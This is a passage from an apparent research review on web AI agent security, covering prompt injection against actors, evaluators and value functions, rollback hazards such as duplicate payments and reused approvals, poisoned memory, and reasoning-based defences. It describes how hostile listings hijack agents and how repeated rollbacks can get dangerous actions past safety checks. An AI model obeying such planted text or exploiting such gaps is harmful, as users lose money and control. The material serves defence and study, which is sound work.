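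AgentRewind provides the clearest rollback comparison using a fairly recent model, GPT-5.4, but its tasks were engineering tasks in an environment it could restore. Rollback-Induced Reflection separated the effects of rollback and reflection, using open models in text simulations. The main branching experiments used GPT-4o, a much older model.

Leaderboards can't fill this gap because they compare whole systems. Claude Opus 5 completed 44.33% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks at maximum effort and 33.01% at medium effort, but the extra reasoning could have gone into planning, reading pages more carefully or checking for mistakes. A useful experiment would keep the model, tasks and computing budget fixed, turn on one recovery method at a time, and repeat every task. Without a fixed budget, a method could appear to help only because it lets the model do more reasoning.

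## Attacks on the components that judge and choose

Evaluators and value functions can make mistakes on their own, but an attacker can also cause them. These components usually read the same web pages as the model that chooses the agent's actions, so anyone who can write on those pages can try to influence the judgments as well as the actions.

In the hotel task, the acting model reads a hostile listing when it chooses what to click. A value function reads the same listing when it scores the page, and a successful attack there gives the wrong room a high score. An evaluator reads it after the attempt and might accept a bad booking, or reject a good one and write a reflection that sends the next attempt to the attacker's hotel.

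### Tracing hostile influence through an agent

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, introduced a way to measure how far such an attack gets, called Agent Robustness Evaluation (ARE). It represents the agent as a graph. Each node is a component, and each edge is an arrow that carries one component's output to the next. The web page is the starting node, and every edge $e$ has a weight:

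$$\lambda(e) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_e}\big[\text{AdvIn}(c)\big]$$

Here $c$ is an output passing along the edge, and $p_e$ gives the probability of each possible output after the attack has run through the earlier components. The adversarial influence, $\text{AdvIn}(c)$, is the highest attack success rate that this output could cause if the attacker did not interfere with any later component. In the experiments it is either 0 or 1. For example, a reflection gets a 1 if a model that followed it perfectly would do what the attacker wants. Because the values are 0 or 1, the weight is the share of runs in which adversarial influence passes along the edge.

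Wu and colleagues give the example of a captioner, a model that describes a page's images in words for the acting model. Suppose 80% of its captions are hostile and the acting model follows half of those. The edge from the captioner to the acting model has a weight of 0.8, because 80% of actions would serve the attacker if the acting model followed every hostile caption. The edge leaving the acting model has a weight of $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, because the acting model blocks half of that influence and 40% of actions serve the attacker.

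A run in which an edge carries nothing counts as 0 toward that edge's weight. If an evaluator accepts 40% of first attempts, the agent makes a second attempt in only 60% of runs, so no edge into that attempt can have a weight above 0.6.

### An attacker with one listing

To apply the framework, Wu and colleagues built 200 tasks on the shopping, classifieds and forum sites of VisualWebArena. They started from tasks that an earlier agent could complete without an attack. For each one, they picked an image or text that the agent would encounter, chose a goal for the attacker, and wrote a program to check whether the agent fulfilled that goal. Some goals were to misinform the agent, for instance about a product's price or colour, and others were to redirect it, such as by getting it to put the attacker's product in the cart.

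The attacker is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who controls only their own listing. They can't change the user's request, the agent's instructions, other people's listings or the site's design. Depending on the test, they can add one piece of text or alter one image in a way that people wouldn't notice. The image takes up less than 5% of the screenshot.

Attacks often succeeded even with this limited access. With GPT-4o as the acting model, text attacks succeeded in 40% of tasks. Image attacks succeeded in 31% when the agent used a separate captioner whose weights the attacker knew, 19% when GPT-4o wrote the captions itself, and 10% when there were no captions. The older GPT-4V was more vulnerable, with attacks succeeding in up to 67% of tasks.

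Simple defences helped little against the attack that succeeded 31% of the time. Instructions to ignore hostile content made no difference, and having GPT-4o reword the untrusted text lowered the success rate only to 27.5%. A more thorough check had GPT-4o describe every image separately and override any text that contradicted its description. This cut the rate to nearly zero but needed many extra model calls, because 70% of the pages had more than ten images.

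The framework also shows how an attacker could respond to that check. In the earlier test, 38% of GPT-4o's own captions were hostile, so an attacker who switched to that attack could succeed in up to 38% of tasks. This upper limit is the weight of that edge, and Wu and colleagues could calculate it without a new experiment because an edge's weight depends only on the components before it.

### Attacking the evaluator

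The next experiments started from the GPT-4o agent with the separate captioner, where attacks succeeded 31% of the time. Wu and colleagues added either an evaluator, which could reject the first attempt and write a reflection for a second, or a value function. They simulated an attack on a component by giving it the hostile caption, and a clean component by giving it a normal one. The table shows attack success rates:

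| Components that received the hostile caption | With an evaluator | With a value function |
|---|---|---|
| Acting model, in an agent without a judge | 31% | 31% |
| Acting model only | 25% | 26% |
| Acting model and judge | 36% | 38% |
| Judge only | 8% | 8% |

A clean evaluator helped by rejecting some of the hijacked attempts. The first attempt served the attacker in 31% of all runs, and the evaluator accepted the hijacked attempt in 18% of all runs. The second attempt served the attacker in another 7%, so the attack succeeded in 25% of runs overall.

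When the evaluator also received the hostile caption, it accepted hijacked first attempts in 21% of runs. It also rejected more good attempts, and its reflections were hostile in 6% of runs. The attack succeeded in 36% of runs overall, so the remaining 15 points must have come from second attempts.

Much of the damage therefore came from retrying. If the agent had stopped whenever the evaluator rejected an attempt, the attacker would have succeeded in 18% of runs with the clean evaluator and 21% with the attacked one, both below the 31% for an agent with no evaluator. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in other agents, mostly with an attacker who could write to the agent's plan. In that study, making a reviewer's warning stop the run cut attack success from 48.3% to 10.8%. However, an agent that stops loses its chance to fix ordinary mistakes.

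Attacking only the evaluator succeeded in 8% of runs, although the acting model received no hostile input except the evaluator's reflections. The evaluator wrote hostile reflections in 9% of runs, so the acting model followed nearly all of them. In the original attack, 92% of captions were hostile, but the acting model followed only about a third of those. The acting model may follow reflections more often because they arrive as advice from the agent's own software. But 9% is only about 18 tasks, and those tasks may have been unusually easy to attack.

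### Attacking the value function

Wu and colleagues tested branching with a small version of Koh and colleagues' tree search, in which the agent compares up to three actions one step ahead. A clean value function lowered attack success from 31% to 26%, because it tended to give higher scores to actions that served the user. When the attack reached both the acting model and the value function, success rose to 38%, because the acting model proposed hostile actions and the value function gave them high scores.

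When the attack reached only the value function, it still succeeded in 8% of tasks. Wu and colleagues summarise the problem as "the more the agent explores, the more it can be exploited". Tree search tries actions that the acting model considers unlikely, including some that suit the attacker. The agent would probably never take these actions without search, but a misled value function can give one of them the highest score.

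Having more candidates may not help much against an attack. When an acting model makes a random mistake, another of its suggestions may well be right, but *SecInfer* (2025) argues that hostile instructions push a model's samples towards the same wrong result. It found that general methods of sampling more answers gave only limited protection against prompt injection. If all the candidates serve the attacker, even an uncompromised value function can't choose a good one.

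### How far these results go

The evidence for a difference between clean and attacked judges is stronger than the evidence that an attacked judge is worse than none. If each rate covers all 200 tasks, the increase from 31% to 36% is ten tasks, and the increase from 31% to 38% is 14. Treating the samples as independent, these increases are only about 1.1 and 1.5 standard errors, while the 11- and 12-point gaps between clean and attacked judges are about 2.4 and 2.6. A paired test would be more informative, but it requires the result of each task.

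The experiments were run in 2024 with GPT-4o, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's models. The agent had at most two attempts and searched one step ahead, whereas Koh and colleagues' original search went up to five steps ahead. More attempts or a deeper search might give the attacker more opportunities, or give a clean judge more chances to notice something wrong. Wu and colleagues describe their attacks as a lower bound on the risk, since a determined attacker might find better ones.

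No later published experiment appears to attack the value function of a web agent that uses tree search, but recent work has tested attacks on related designs. In *PlanFlip* (2026), agents without a critic accepted every plan that an attacker had tampered with, and agents with a critic still accepted some. *PEAR* (2025) tested agents in which one model plans and another carries out the plan. Attacks on the planner did the most harm, and the set-ups that performed best on ordinary tasks were often easier to attack. Neither result shows what would happen to a current browser agent with a compromised judge.

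### Reading more pages

Each of the 200 tasks begins on the page with the hostile content. This makes sense for measuring resistance, because an agent can't resist an attack it never encounters, but it doesn't capture how recovery methods such as search and repeated attempts often lead the agent to read more pages. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) points out a related gap in existing benchmarks, which don't examine when in its sequence of actions an agent meets hostile content.

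If a share $h$ of pages is hostile and the agent reads $n$ of them, its chance of meeting at least one hostile page is

$$P = 1 - (1-h)^n$$

This assumes that each page is hostile or harmless independently of the others. With $h = 2\%$, an agent that reads 5 pages has a 10% chance of meeting a hostile one, and an agent that reads 15 has a 26% chance. The 2% is an illustration, but it could describe results pages with 20 listings each if one listing in a thousand were hostile.

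Multiplying these chances by the attack success rates of Wu and colleagues gives a rough idea of the overall risk:

| Agent | Pages read | Chance of meeting a hostile page | Attack success once it does | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5 | 9.6% | 31% | 3.0% |
| Search, clean value function | 15 | 26.1% | 26% | 6.8% |
| Search, attacked value function | 15 | 26.1% | 38% | 9.9% |

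In this example, search more than doubles the risk even when the value function is clean. The benefit of the clean value function disappears once the agent reads six pages instead of five. The calculation may overstate the risk because it treats a page that the agent sees briefly in one branch the same as a page on which it starts the task.

The measured share of hostile pages on the public web is far below 2%. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive and confirmed injected instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight in a million. At that rate, an agent that reads 15 pages per task would encounter such a page in about one of every 8,000 tasks. Many of the instructions were also in parts of the page that the browser doesn't display, so they would not reach an agent that works from screenshots.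 When asked to summarise such pages, the 13 models tested complied with the injected instructions at most 8% of the time.

These figures probably understate the risk for some tasks. The search relied on known phrases, so it missed unfamiliar attacks, and random web pages poorly represent booking sites where sellers compete for customers. The number of attacks may also be growing. Google scanned several versions of the same archive, which leaves out most social media, and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, although most were unsophisticated.

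The independence assumption is also doubtful, because the 9,676 pages came from only 285 of nearly 25 million hosts. If 2% of sites were hostile and every page on them carried an attack, an agent that read 15 pages on one site would have a 2% chance of encountering an attack, while an agent that read one page on each of 15 sites would have a 26% chance. Exploring unfamiliar sites would therefore add much more risk than going back and forth on one. On a marketplace, though, each seller is a separate source, so opening more listings on one site could still raise the risk.

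Recovery methods differ in how much extra web content the system has to read. WebDreamer compares simulated outcomes without opening new pages, although hostile text on the current page can still distort its predictions. Running several complete attempts can add much more reading. *MolmoWeb* (2026), a web agent, gained more than 20 percentage points on WebVoyager when it ran four attempts in parallel and had a model select the best. The four attempts can involve up to four times as much browsing, and the judging model has to assess all of them.

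### Keeping the judge away from the page

Developers can respond by giving the judge only information that an attacker can't write. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes such a judge, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action that Google's browser agent proposes. The critic receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic vetoes it and sends feedback to the acting model, which can try another plan or return control to the user. Google Cloud lists the critic among the protections for Chrome's "auto browse" feature.

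The results of Wu and colleagues support this idea only indirectly. Their clean judge read the attacker's page with a normal caption, so it was not isolated from the web and could use evidence that Chrome's critic doesn't have. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context but argues that its job is also simpler, since it only approves or rejects an action. He doesn't report how many attacks it stops.

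An isolated judge could still be given the user's request and a description of the proposed action, perhaps including the site and the type of action. That should be enough to stop an agent that tries to send the user's passport details to a stranger while booking a hotel. But if a listing makes a non-refundable room look refundable, the agent's proposal to hold a room in Lisbon for 14 November matches the user's request, and the judge would need the page to detect the problem. Isolation therefore seems to work better against attacks that redirect the agent than against attacks that misinform it.

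Removing everything untrusted would leave very little of a typical page. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives an example in which software replaces all untrusted text in an accessibility tree with placeholders. The tree still shows that the page has links, headings and a search box, but not their text. A hotel page in this form would show a judge that text was present, but not the price or the cancellation terms.

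Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested a judge with such a narrow view by inserting faults into the runs of a simulated support desk. When the faults didn't change the final reply, a judge that saw only the request and the reply couldn't tell faulty runs from the original, correct ones, because its input was identical. It flagged both equally often, between 34% and 76% of the time depending on the type of fault. When it saw every step and was instructed to check each one, it told the two apart perfectly.

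An attacker can also influence an isolated judge through the acting model. That model has read the page, so the attacker may have shaped the action it proposes and the reasons it gives. In the ARE framework's terms, isolation removes the edge from the page to the judge but leaves the one from the acting model. Parker therefore claims only that web content can't poison the critic directly. Withholding the acting model's reasoning from the judge would reduce this influence, but *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that the share of genuine successes judges recognised was up to 13 percentage points lower without that reasoning.

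Parker also describes a component that receives no untrusted content and limits which sites the agent can read and act on. These limits should reduce exposure to hostile pages on unrelated sites, but not to a hostile review on the booking site itself.

A possible compromise is to show the judge the parts of a page that the site controls and withhold what other people have written. On a booking site, the judge might see a standard "refundable" label and the total price, but not the hotel's description or guest reviews. It could then check the user's main requirements with less exposure to planted instructions. The software would have to tell the two kinds of content apart reliably, and a dishonest hotel could still enter false terms in the standard fields.

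## Security failures that rollback can cause

Rollback can make an agent unsafe even if no attacker has misled its judge and every component works as designed. Suppose the agent places the hold at step 11 of the hotel task, the hotel records it, and the connection drops before the confirmation page loads. The software then restores the checkpoint from just before step 11. The restored notes contain no record of the hold, so the agent places a second one, and the user now has two rooms on hold.

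### Execution continuity

Such a restore breaks a property that *Safe to Resume?* calls execution continuity. Execution continuity requires the state, decisions, assumptions and effects that an agent carries across a restore to be consistent with one another, as they would be in a valid, uninterrupted run. The requirement covers only security-relevant items, such as an approval, a completed check or a payment.

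In simplified notation, the state from which the agent resumes is

$$X = (A_{t_1},\; B_{t_2},\; W_{t_3})$$

$A$ is the part of the agent system's state that the checkpoint saved at time $t_1$, such as its conversation or files. $B$ is the state that the checkpoint leaves out, which may be newer or older than the checkpoint. $W$ is the state of the outside world at the time of the restore, $t_3$. The agent can therefore resume with state from three different times.

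Such a mixture can be impossible in an uninterrupted run, such as a passed safety check paired with an unchecked file. It can also look normal but allow an action that an uninterrupted run would not, such as a second payment under a single approval.

### Five ways a correct restore can go wrong

*Incomplete internal state* means that the checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs. Suppose it saves the agent's notes but not the browser's state. After a crash, the notes show that the "free cancellation" filter is on, but the browser opens an unfiltered list. The agent relies on its notes and picks the cheapest room, which may not have free cancellation.

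An *inconsistent checkpoint* is complete, but its parts were saved at different times. An agent might correct a misspelled guest name in a form and then note that it has checked the form. If a rollback restores that note with the uncorrected form, the agent submits the misspelled name without checking again.

*Changed external state* means that the restored information was correct when the software saved it but is now out of date. For example, an agent saves a list of employees who should receive confidential documents. One of them leaves the company, the software restores the old list, and the agent sends the documents to the former employee.

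After a rollback, an agent can repeat a step and get a different result, because language models and websites don't always respond the same way twice. If the step is a safety check, repeating it gives a dangerous action another chance to pass. A check that misses 10% of dangerous actions would let one through within five tries 41% of the time, if each try is independent. Anyone who can keep triggering rollbacks could therefore eventually get a dangerous action past a fairly good check.

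*Unrecorded external effects* cause the double hold in the hotel example. The agent's action has a lasting external effect, but the rollback erases the agent's record of it. The agent may then repeat the action. It may also lose the reservation number it needs to cancel the original hold, leaving that hold in place and untracked.

### How common the failures are

*Safe to Resume?* took 347 task traces from two benchmarks and ran the tasks on five systems, for 1,735 executions in total. The tasks involved terminals, databases and a simulated household. For each execution, it restored a randomly chosen checkpoint using the system's own recovery mechanism and looked for the five failures.

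The systems restore different things. LangGraph and CrewAI, which developers use to build agent workflows, restore the workflow's own records. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, and Cline, a coding agent, mainly restore files. E2B restores a whole cloud sandbox, including its files, memory and running programs. The table shows the share of executions with each failure. The rates for individual systems are calculated from the published counts.

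| System | Incomplete internal state | Inconsistent checkpoint | Changed external state | Different replay | Unrecorded external effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All five | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

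Saving the whole sandbox eliminated both kinds of internal failure but couldn't prevent the other three. The systems also saved checkpoints at different times, so the table shouldn't be read as a security ranking. CrewAI, for instance, shows 0% for changed external state because its checkpoints were saved at the start of a task, before the agent depended on anything external.

These rates also measure hazards rather than successful attacks. The researchers defined security relevance broadly, counting any state or output that could make the task fail or alter its outcome if changed. A different replay may even be what the user wants, since the reason for going back is usually to do something else. To test whether the hazards were exploitable, the researchers sampled 30 and built an attack on each, and all 30 attacks worked. The attacks assumed that the attacker had supplied some of the agent's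 instructions.

They also demonstrated three complete attacks, none of which tampered with a checkpoint. In Hermes, the restore brought back infected files but kept the scan result for the cleaned versions, so the agent released malicious code as verified. In Cline, a forwarding rule meant for a test mailbox ended up on a real one because the mail service had switched mailboxes in the meantime. In LangGraph, one approval led to two payments.

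A simple partial remedy for some of these hazards is to record specific details instead of phrases whose meaning depends on the circumstances. The researchers found 1,357 such phrases in the agents' records, most often "now" (222 times) and "current state" (178). An agent that writes "the user approved the current price" may apply that approval to a higher price after a restore. If it writes "the user approved €90 for 14 November", the agent or its software can detect the change by comparing the two prices.

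### Why changing the order of steps doesn't help

The agent cannot prevent both duplicate and missing holds just by changing when it records each action. If it records a hold after placing it, a failure between the two steps leads to a second hold. If it records the hold first, a failure before placing it leaves the user with no room and a record that the booking is done.

*Safe to Resume?* tested both orders in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages, or created or changed resources. The researchers deliberately caused a failure between the action and the record, then resumed from the latest checkpoint. Acting first led to a wrong result in 90 workflows, and recording first in 93. Every run included a failure at the worst moment, so these figures don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. They do show that the agent needs help from something outside the checkpoint.

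The usual safeguard against duplicate requests is an idempotency key, a unique identifier sent with each request. If a payment service receives the same key twice, it treats the second request as a retry and doesn't charge the customer again. This works for conventional software, which can resend exactly the same request. But *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model may write a new identifier after a restore, so the service treats the retry as a new payment.

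They tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the open model Qwen3-32B and connected to a simulated bank that rejected repeated identifiers. A duplicate transfer occurred in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (69% to 100% with a restore, 0% to 31% without). The checkpoint came just before the transfer, so the experiment shows what happens when a restore erases the agent's record of a payment, but not how often that occurs. A sensible precaution would be to have ordinary software create the identifier and store it where rollback can't erase it.

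A restore can also bring back permission that the agent has already used. In another test, the agent held a single-use approval token, which is digital proof that a manager had authorised one action. After a restore, the agent had the token again and no record of using it. A service that checked only whether the token was genuine accepted it again in both attempts. When the service kept its own list of used tokens, it rejected every reuse. The sample is tiny, but the reason for the difference is clear, since the rollback erased the agent's record but did not affect the service's list.

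Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of side-effect problems, such as repeated tool calls, in all of them. No framework guaranteed that an external action would happen exactly once.

### Recording effects and returning the old result

Their proposed remedy, ACRFence, sits between the agent and its tools and keeps a log of every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log. There are three possible responses:

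- If the request has the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded result without repeating the action.
- If an important detail differs, such as the recipient or the amount, it blocks the request, shows the agent the earlier action and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch.
- If the request would reuse a spent credential, it warns the agent before the request goes out.

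In the hotel example, a second attempt to hold the same room for 14 November would return the existing confirmation. If the agent had held a room for 15 November by mistake and rolled back to correct it, ACRFence would block the new request because the date was different, and show the agent the earlier hold. The agent could then cancel that hold before booking the correct date.

The comparison is harder when a user wants two identical rooms, because the two requests are identical and ACRFence might mistake the second for a retry. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the model comparing requests could misclassify them or that an attacker could deceive it. They haven't implemented or tested ACRFence, so nobody knows how much protection it offers or how much overhead it adds.

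### Holding effects until the task is ready

Transactional systems delay risky actions until the software has approved a group of steps. The idea comes from databases, where a transaction takes effect either completely or not at all.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) runs reversible actions immediately and stores a way to undo each one. It holds irreversible actions, such as sending an email, and returns a message to the agent that the action is queued. If the group of steps succeeds, Atomix releases the held actions. Otherwise, it discards them and undoes the reversible ones in reverse order.

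The main test of irreversible actions used real email and webhook messages (automatic notifications between web services). The workflow failed in five ways, including a timeout and a rejected plan, and in each case the message should not have gone out.

| Method | Unwanted messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Undoing actions afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
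| Atomix with the message wrongly labelled | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method delivered all 500 messages that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't avoid unwanted messages by blocking everything. Two older transactional methods also sent no unwanted messages, but they needed 50 and 30 lines of custom code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Atomix's own software added microseconds of delay, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

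Atomix did less for ordinary task success. On customer-service tasks where 30% of tool calls failed, agents with Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, while agents that restored a checkpoint and retried completed 16. Most other methods completed almost none. The evidence doesn't show that Atomix recovers from faults better than ordinary rollback, so the reason to prefer it is that it prevents unwanted actions.

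Atomix's weak point is the labelling of actions as reversible or irreversible. In their travel booking example, Mohammadi and colleagues treat the hotel reservation as reversible for a cancellation fee, so Atomix would place it immediately. That is reasonable for a refundable room, but if the agent has chosen a non-refundable one, the label lets through a booking that the software can't undo. Even with correct labels, Atomix can't guarantee an all-or-nothing result when a task includes two irreversible actions, since one may succeed before the other fails.

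*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines held actions with a private working copy of the agent's files. It also tracks where each piece of information came from and checks the whole chain of steps before making anything permanent. After a crash, it resends an action that may already have gone out only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. If the outcome is unclear, it marks the action for review or a corrective step. This may leave a task unfinished, but an unsent message is usually easier to fix than a duplicate payment.

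Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in its test before they did damage. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14 and detected another five only afterwards. Chen and colleagues built these workflows around risks that appear only across several steps, which Cordon is designed to detect, so it may do less well against other risks. The workflows also mostly involved leaked secrets and unsafe file changes rather than repeated bookings.

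Cordon undid local changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent resumed correctly in all 15 checks. With Cordon, tasks finished about a quarter faster and used about a quarter fewer tokens. These savings are hard to interpret because the comparison used the same risky workflows, some of which may have ended early when Cordon stopped them. The comparison also left out the time spent waiting for a person's approval, which could easily be the largest delay.

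### What carries over to a browser

These experiments mostly tested coding and workflow agents, which call tools with clear names and inputs. The same cause of failure applies to web agents, since restoring a browser doesn't restore the website's database, but the failure rates are probably different. The 2.3% rate for unrecorded external effects seems too low for agents that book and pay, because few tasks in *Safe to Resume?* changed anything on an outside service.

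The remedies are harder to transfer to browsers. A request to an email tool includes the recipient and the message, but a command like "click 27" doesn't show whether the click opens a photo or books a room. Cordon rejects or flags actions whose effects it can't identify, and in a browser that could include most clicks. Software could read the button's label and the form around it, but WebOperator's attempt to recognise destructive clicks in advance produced many false alarms.

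Delaying an action also works only if the agent can continue without the site's response. In the hotel task, placing the hold is almost the last step, so the software could delay that click until it has checked the date, price and cancellation terms. It couldn't delay an early click that creates an account if every later page requires a login.

Checking whether an action went through before retrying it should work well for web agents too. *Verified Tool Calls and the Non-Atomic Failure Gap* (2026), discussing a study by Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, explains that a request can time out after the server has already acted on it. In that study, an agent that checked first made far fewer duplicates. At the highest fault level, the duplicate rate fell from 72% to 20% in one workflow and from 76% to 20% in another. A web agent could check by opening the user's list of reservations before it presses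 the button again. The remaining duplicates suggest that one check isn't always enough, and a booking may take some time to appear in the list.

Developers can also protect approvals without the website's cooperation. Cordon ties each approval to a particular action, destination and period. For the hotel task, the software could store "one room at this hotel, 14 November, up to €90" outside the checkpoint and mark it as used when the agent presses the button. A restored agent would then have to ask the user again before making a second booking. If the first click never reached the hotel, the question would be unnecessary, but only a minor inconvenience.

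### Memory that survives the rollback

A log of completed actions has to survive a rollback to be useful, but other information that survives can be harmful. Rollback-Induced Reflection, for example, stores its lessons outside the checkpoints so that the agent doesn't repeat a mistake. Suppose a hostile listing claims that only a certain partner site shows refundable rooms, and the agent records this as a lesson. The rollback removes the listing from the agent's input but leaves the lesson, which now looks like the agent's own knowledge.

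This is an inference, since no published experiment appears to have tested whether injected text survives a rollback in this way. There is good evidence, however, that it can survive in memory after the page is gone. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had web agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash read hostile pages during ordinary tasks. They then gave the agents unrelated tasks and counted how often the agents carried out the planted commands.

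The attack's success depended heavily on what the agent stored. It succeeded in about 77% of the later tasks when memory kept the raw history, about 12% when the agent stored written reflections instead, and between 3% and 15% when it stored more condensed lessons. Rewriting seems to remove much of the hostile text as irrelevant. This is somewhat reassuring for systems like Rollback-Induced Reflection, which keep short lessons rather than whole pages.

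It is not a reliable defence, though. If the chance were 12% in each task and the tasks were independent, the agent would carry out the attacker's command at least once in ten tasks 72% of the time. The tasks probably aren't independent, since the outcome depends heavily on whether the memory contains the command. A reflection that contains the command may also be especially persuasive. In the evaluator experiment of Wu, Shah and colleagues, the acting model followed nearly all the hostile reflections it received.

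The experiment may overstate the risk in two ways. Yang and colleagues tested agents that searched a large memory using 300 tasks that led the agent to the hostile site, far more exposure than most users would have. They also designed the injected text to stay in memory, whereas ordinary injections disappeared from short-term memory as new entries replaced them. However, attacks still succeeded more than 60% of the time against three defences that rely on instructions in the prompt.

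Yang and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from, keeping untrusted information separate from instructions, and checking any action that a stored memory has influenced. If someone later identifies a page as hostile, the software could use the record of sources to find every lesson that came from it. The software would also have to find anything the agent derived from those lessons, because a summary can preserve a claim after the original entry is gone. *Always-On Agents*, a review of 435 works on agents with lasting state, found that research has concentrated more on storing and retrieving that state than on controlling or recovering it.

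Deleting all lessons from the abandoned pages would be safer against injection, but the agent would also forget useful facts, such as that a hotel had no refundable rooms, and might open the same listing again. A better rule might be to keep the software's own record of clicks, bookings and used approvals through every rollback, and to treat lessons drawn from pages as unverified claims. The agent could use such a claim to decide where to look next, but would have to confirm it on a current page before booking anything.

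## Reasoning and reflection as defences against prompt injection

A hostile page can't leave a false lesson in an agent's memory if the agent recognises the attack as it reads. Reasoning might help, because a model that writes out its thoughts may notice that an instruction came from a hotel's description and not from the user. But its reasoning could also lead it to obey. Researchers have tested whether models become harder to mislead when they reason for longer or are trained to reflect on attacks.

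### Giving the model longer to think

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They changed only how much computation the models spent on reasoning, and did not train them against the attacks.

In their browsing test, the researchers gave the model a factual question and a web page that contained both the answer and added instructions to output "COMPROMISED". Repeating the instructions more often made the attack stronger, but more reasoning reduced its success rate to zero in most settings. In a harder version, the model received a series of web results with the instructions in the last one. The success rate again approached zero once the model reasoned for long enough.

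This task is much simpler than booking a hotel, because the model read text and gave an answer without clicking anything. The correct answer was still on the page, and no user would want the reply "COMPROMISED", so the attack was easy to recognise.

Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for a model to resist attacks: it must be able to tell the parts of its input apart, there must be rules about what to do, the model must know those rules, and it must apply them correctly to unfamiliar cases. They claim that longer reasoning helps only with the last.

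That limit matters for the hotel task. An agent that follows the rule "follow the user, not the page" will ignore a review that orders AI assistants to book a room at once. But the rule doesn't help if the hotel's description falsely says that the room is refundable, and thinking longer about the description won't expose the lie unless something else on the page contradicts it.

The study also found two ways in which reasoning can fail. One is a "think less" attack, in which the attacker's text gets the model to reason only briefly, making the model easier to mislead. This attack worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, and software could detect it by looking for unusually short reasoning.

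The opposite problem is "nerd sniping", in which the model gets stuck in unproductive thought. At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases with a median amount of reasoning. A very long chain of thought is therefore not a sign that the model has been careful. The extra reasoning may not have caused the attacks to succeed, though, since a confusing attack could both take longer to think about and be more likely to work.

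### Where longer reasoning stops helping

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment with 12 smaller open models. They set a budget of reasoning tokens for each model. The software made the model answer when it reached the budget, and added "Wait" to keep it reasoning if it began to stop early.

One test of prompt injection used a dataset in which each example has a main instruction, data to work on and an unrelated instruction hidden in the data. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the hidden instructions with a budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000 tokens, the largest budget.

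Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to their prompt, which told the models not to follow any instructions in the data. More reasoning gave the models more chance to remember and apply that rule. A web agent whose prompt has no such rule may therefore gain less. The rule is also harder to state for a web agent, because web pages contain many instructions the agent should follow, such as "enter a check-in date".

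Reasoning can also do harm if the text itself matters, as well as the final answer. Suppose each token has at least a probability $p$ of being harmful, for example because it reveals a secret. The chance that a chain of $L$ tokens contains at least one harmful token is then

$$P \geq 1 - (1-p)^L$$

If each reasoning token has a probability $p$ of at least one in 10,000 of being malicious, the chance that the reasoning contains a malicious token is at least 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues judged only the reasoning text, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning budget grew.

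They point out that this isn't very worrying for prompt injection, since the attacker normally wants to change what the model does, not what it thinks. A model may also have to mention a hostile instruction to reject it. The result matters more when an attacker can read the reasoning and it contains something secret. Hiding the reasoning isn't a complete solution, because participants in a red-teaming contest got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning.

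A more serious problem arises if the model can act while it is still reasoning. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they could call tools inside their chain of thought. The robustness of Phi-4-reasoning fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The models had no real built-in tools, so this is only early evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. If the software carries out a call as soon as it appears, further reasoning can't undo it. An agent that finishes reasoning before it clicks avoids this risk.

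### Training on the agent's own failures

If the value of reasoning depends on applying the right rule, training could teach a model what to look for. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, did this for agents that use software tools. Their method has four steps:

1. **Add attacks to good trajectories.** A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes malicious tasks that the agent's tools could carry out. The software inserts them at random points in the tools' output. The correct next action stays the same, because the user's request hasn't changed.
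2. **Sample the agent's own actions.** At each step, the untrained agent proposes three actions. Some of them follow the attacker's instructions.
3. **Explain the right action.** The stronger model sees the history, the location of the attack, the correct action and the agent's proposals. It writes a short passage that restates the user's goal, identifies the attack, and explains why the correct action is better and what the bad ones could lead to.
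4. **Train on the explanation and the action.** The agent learns to produce both from the history alone, without being told where the attack is.

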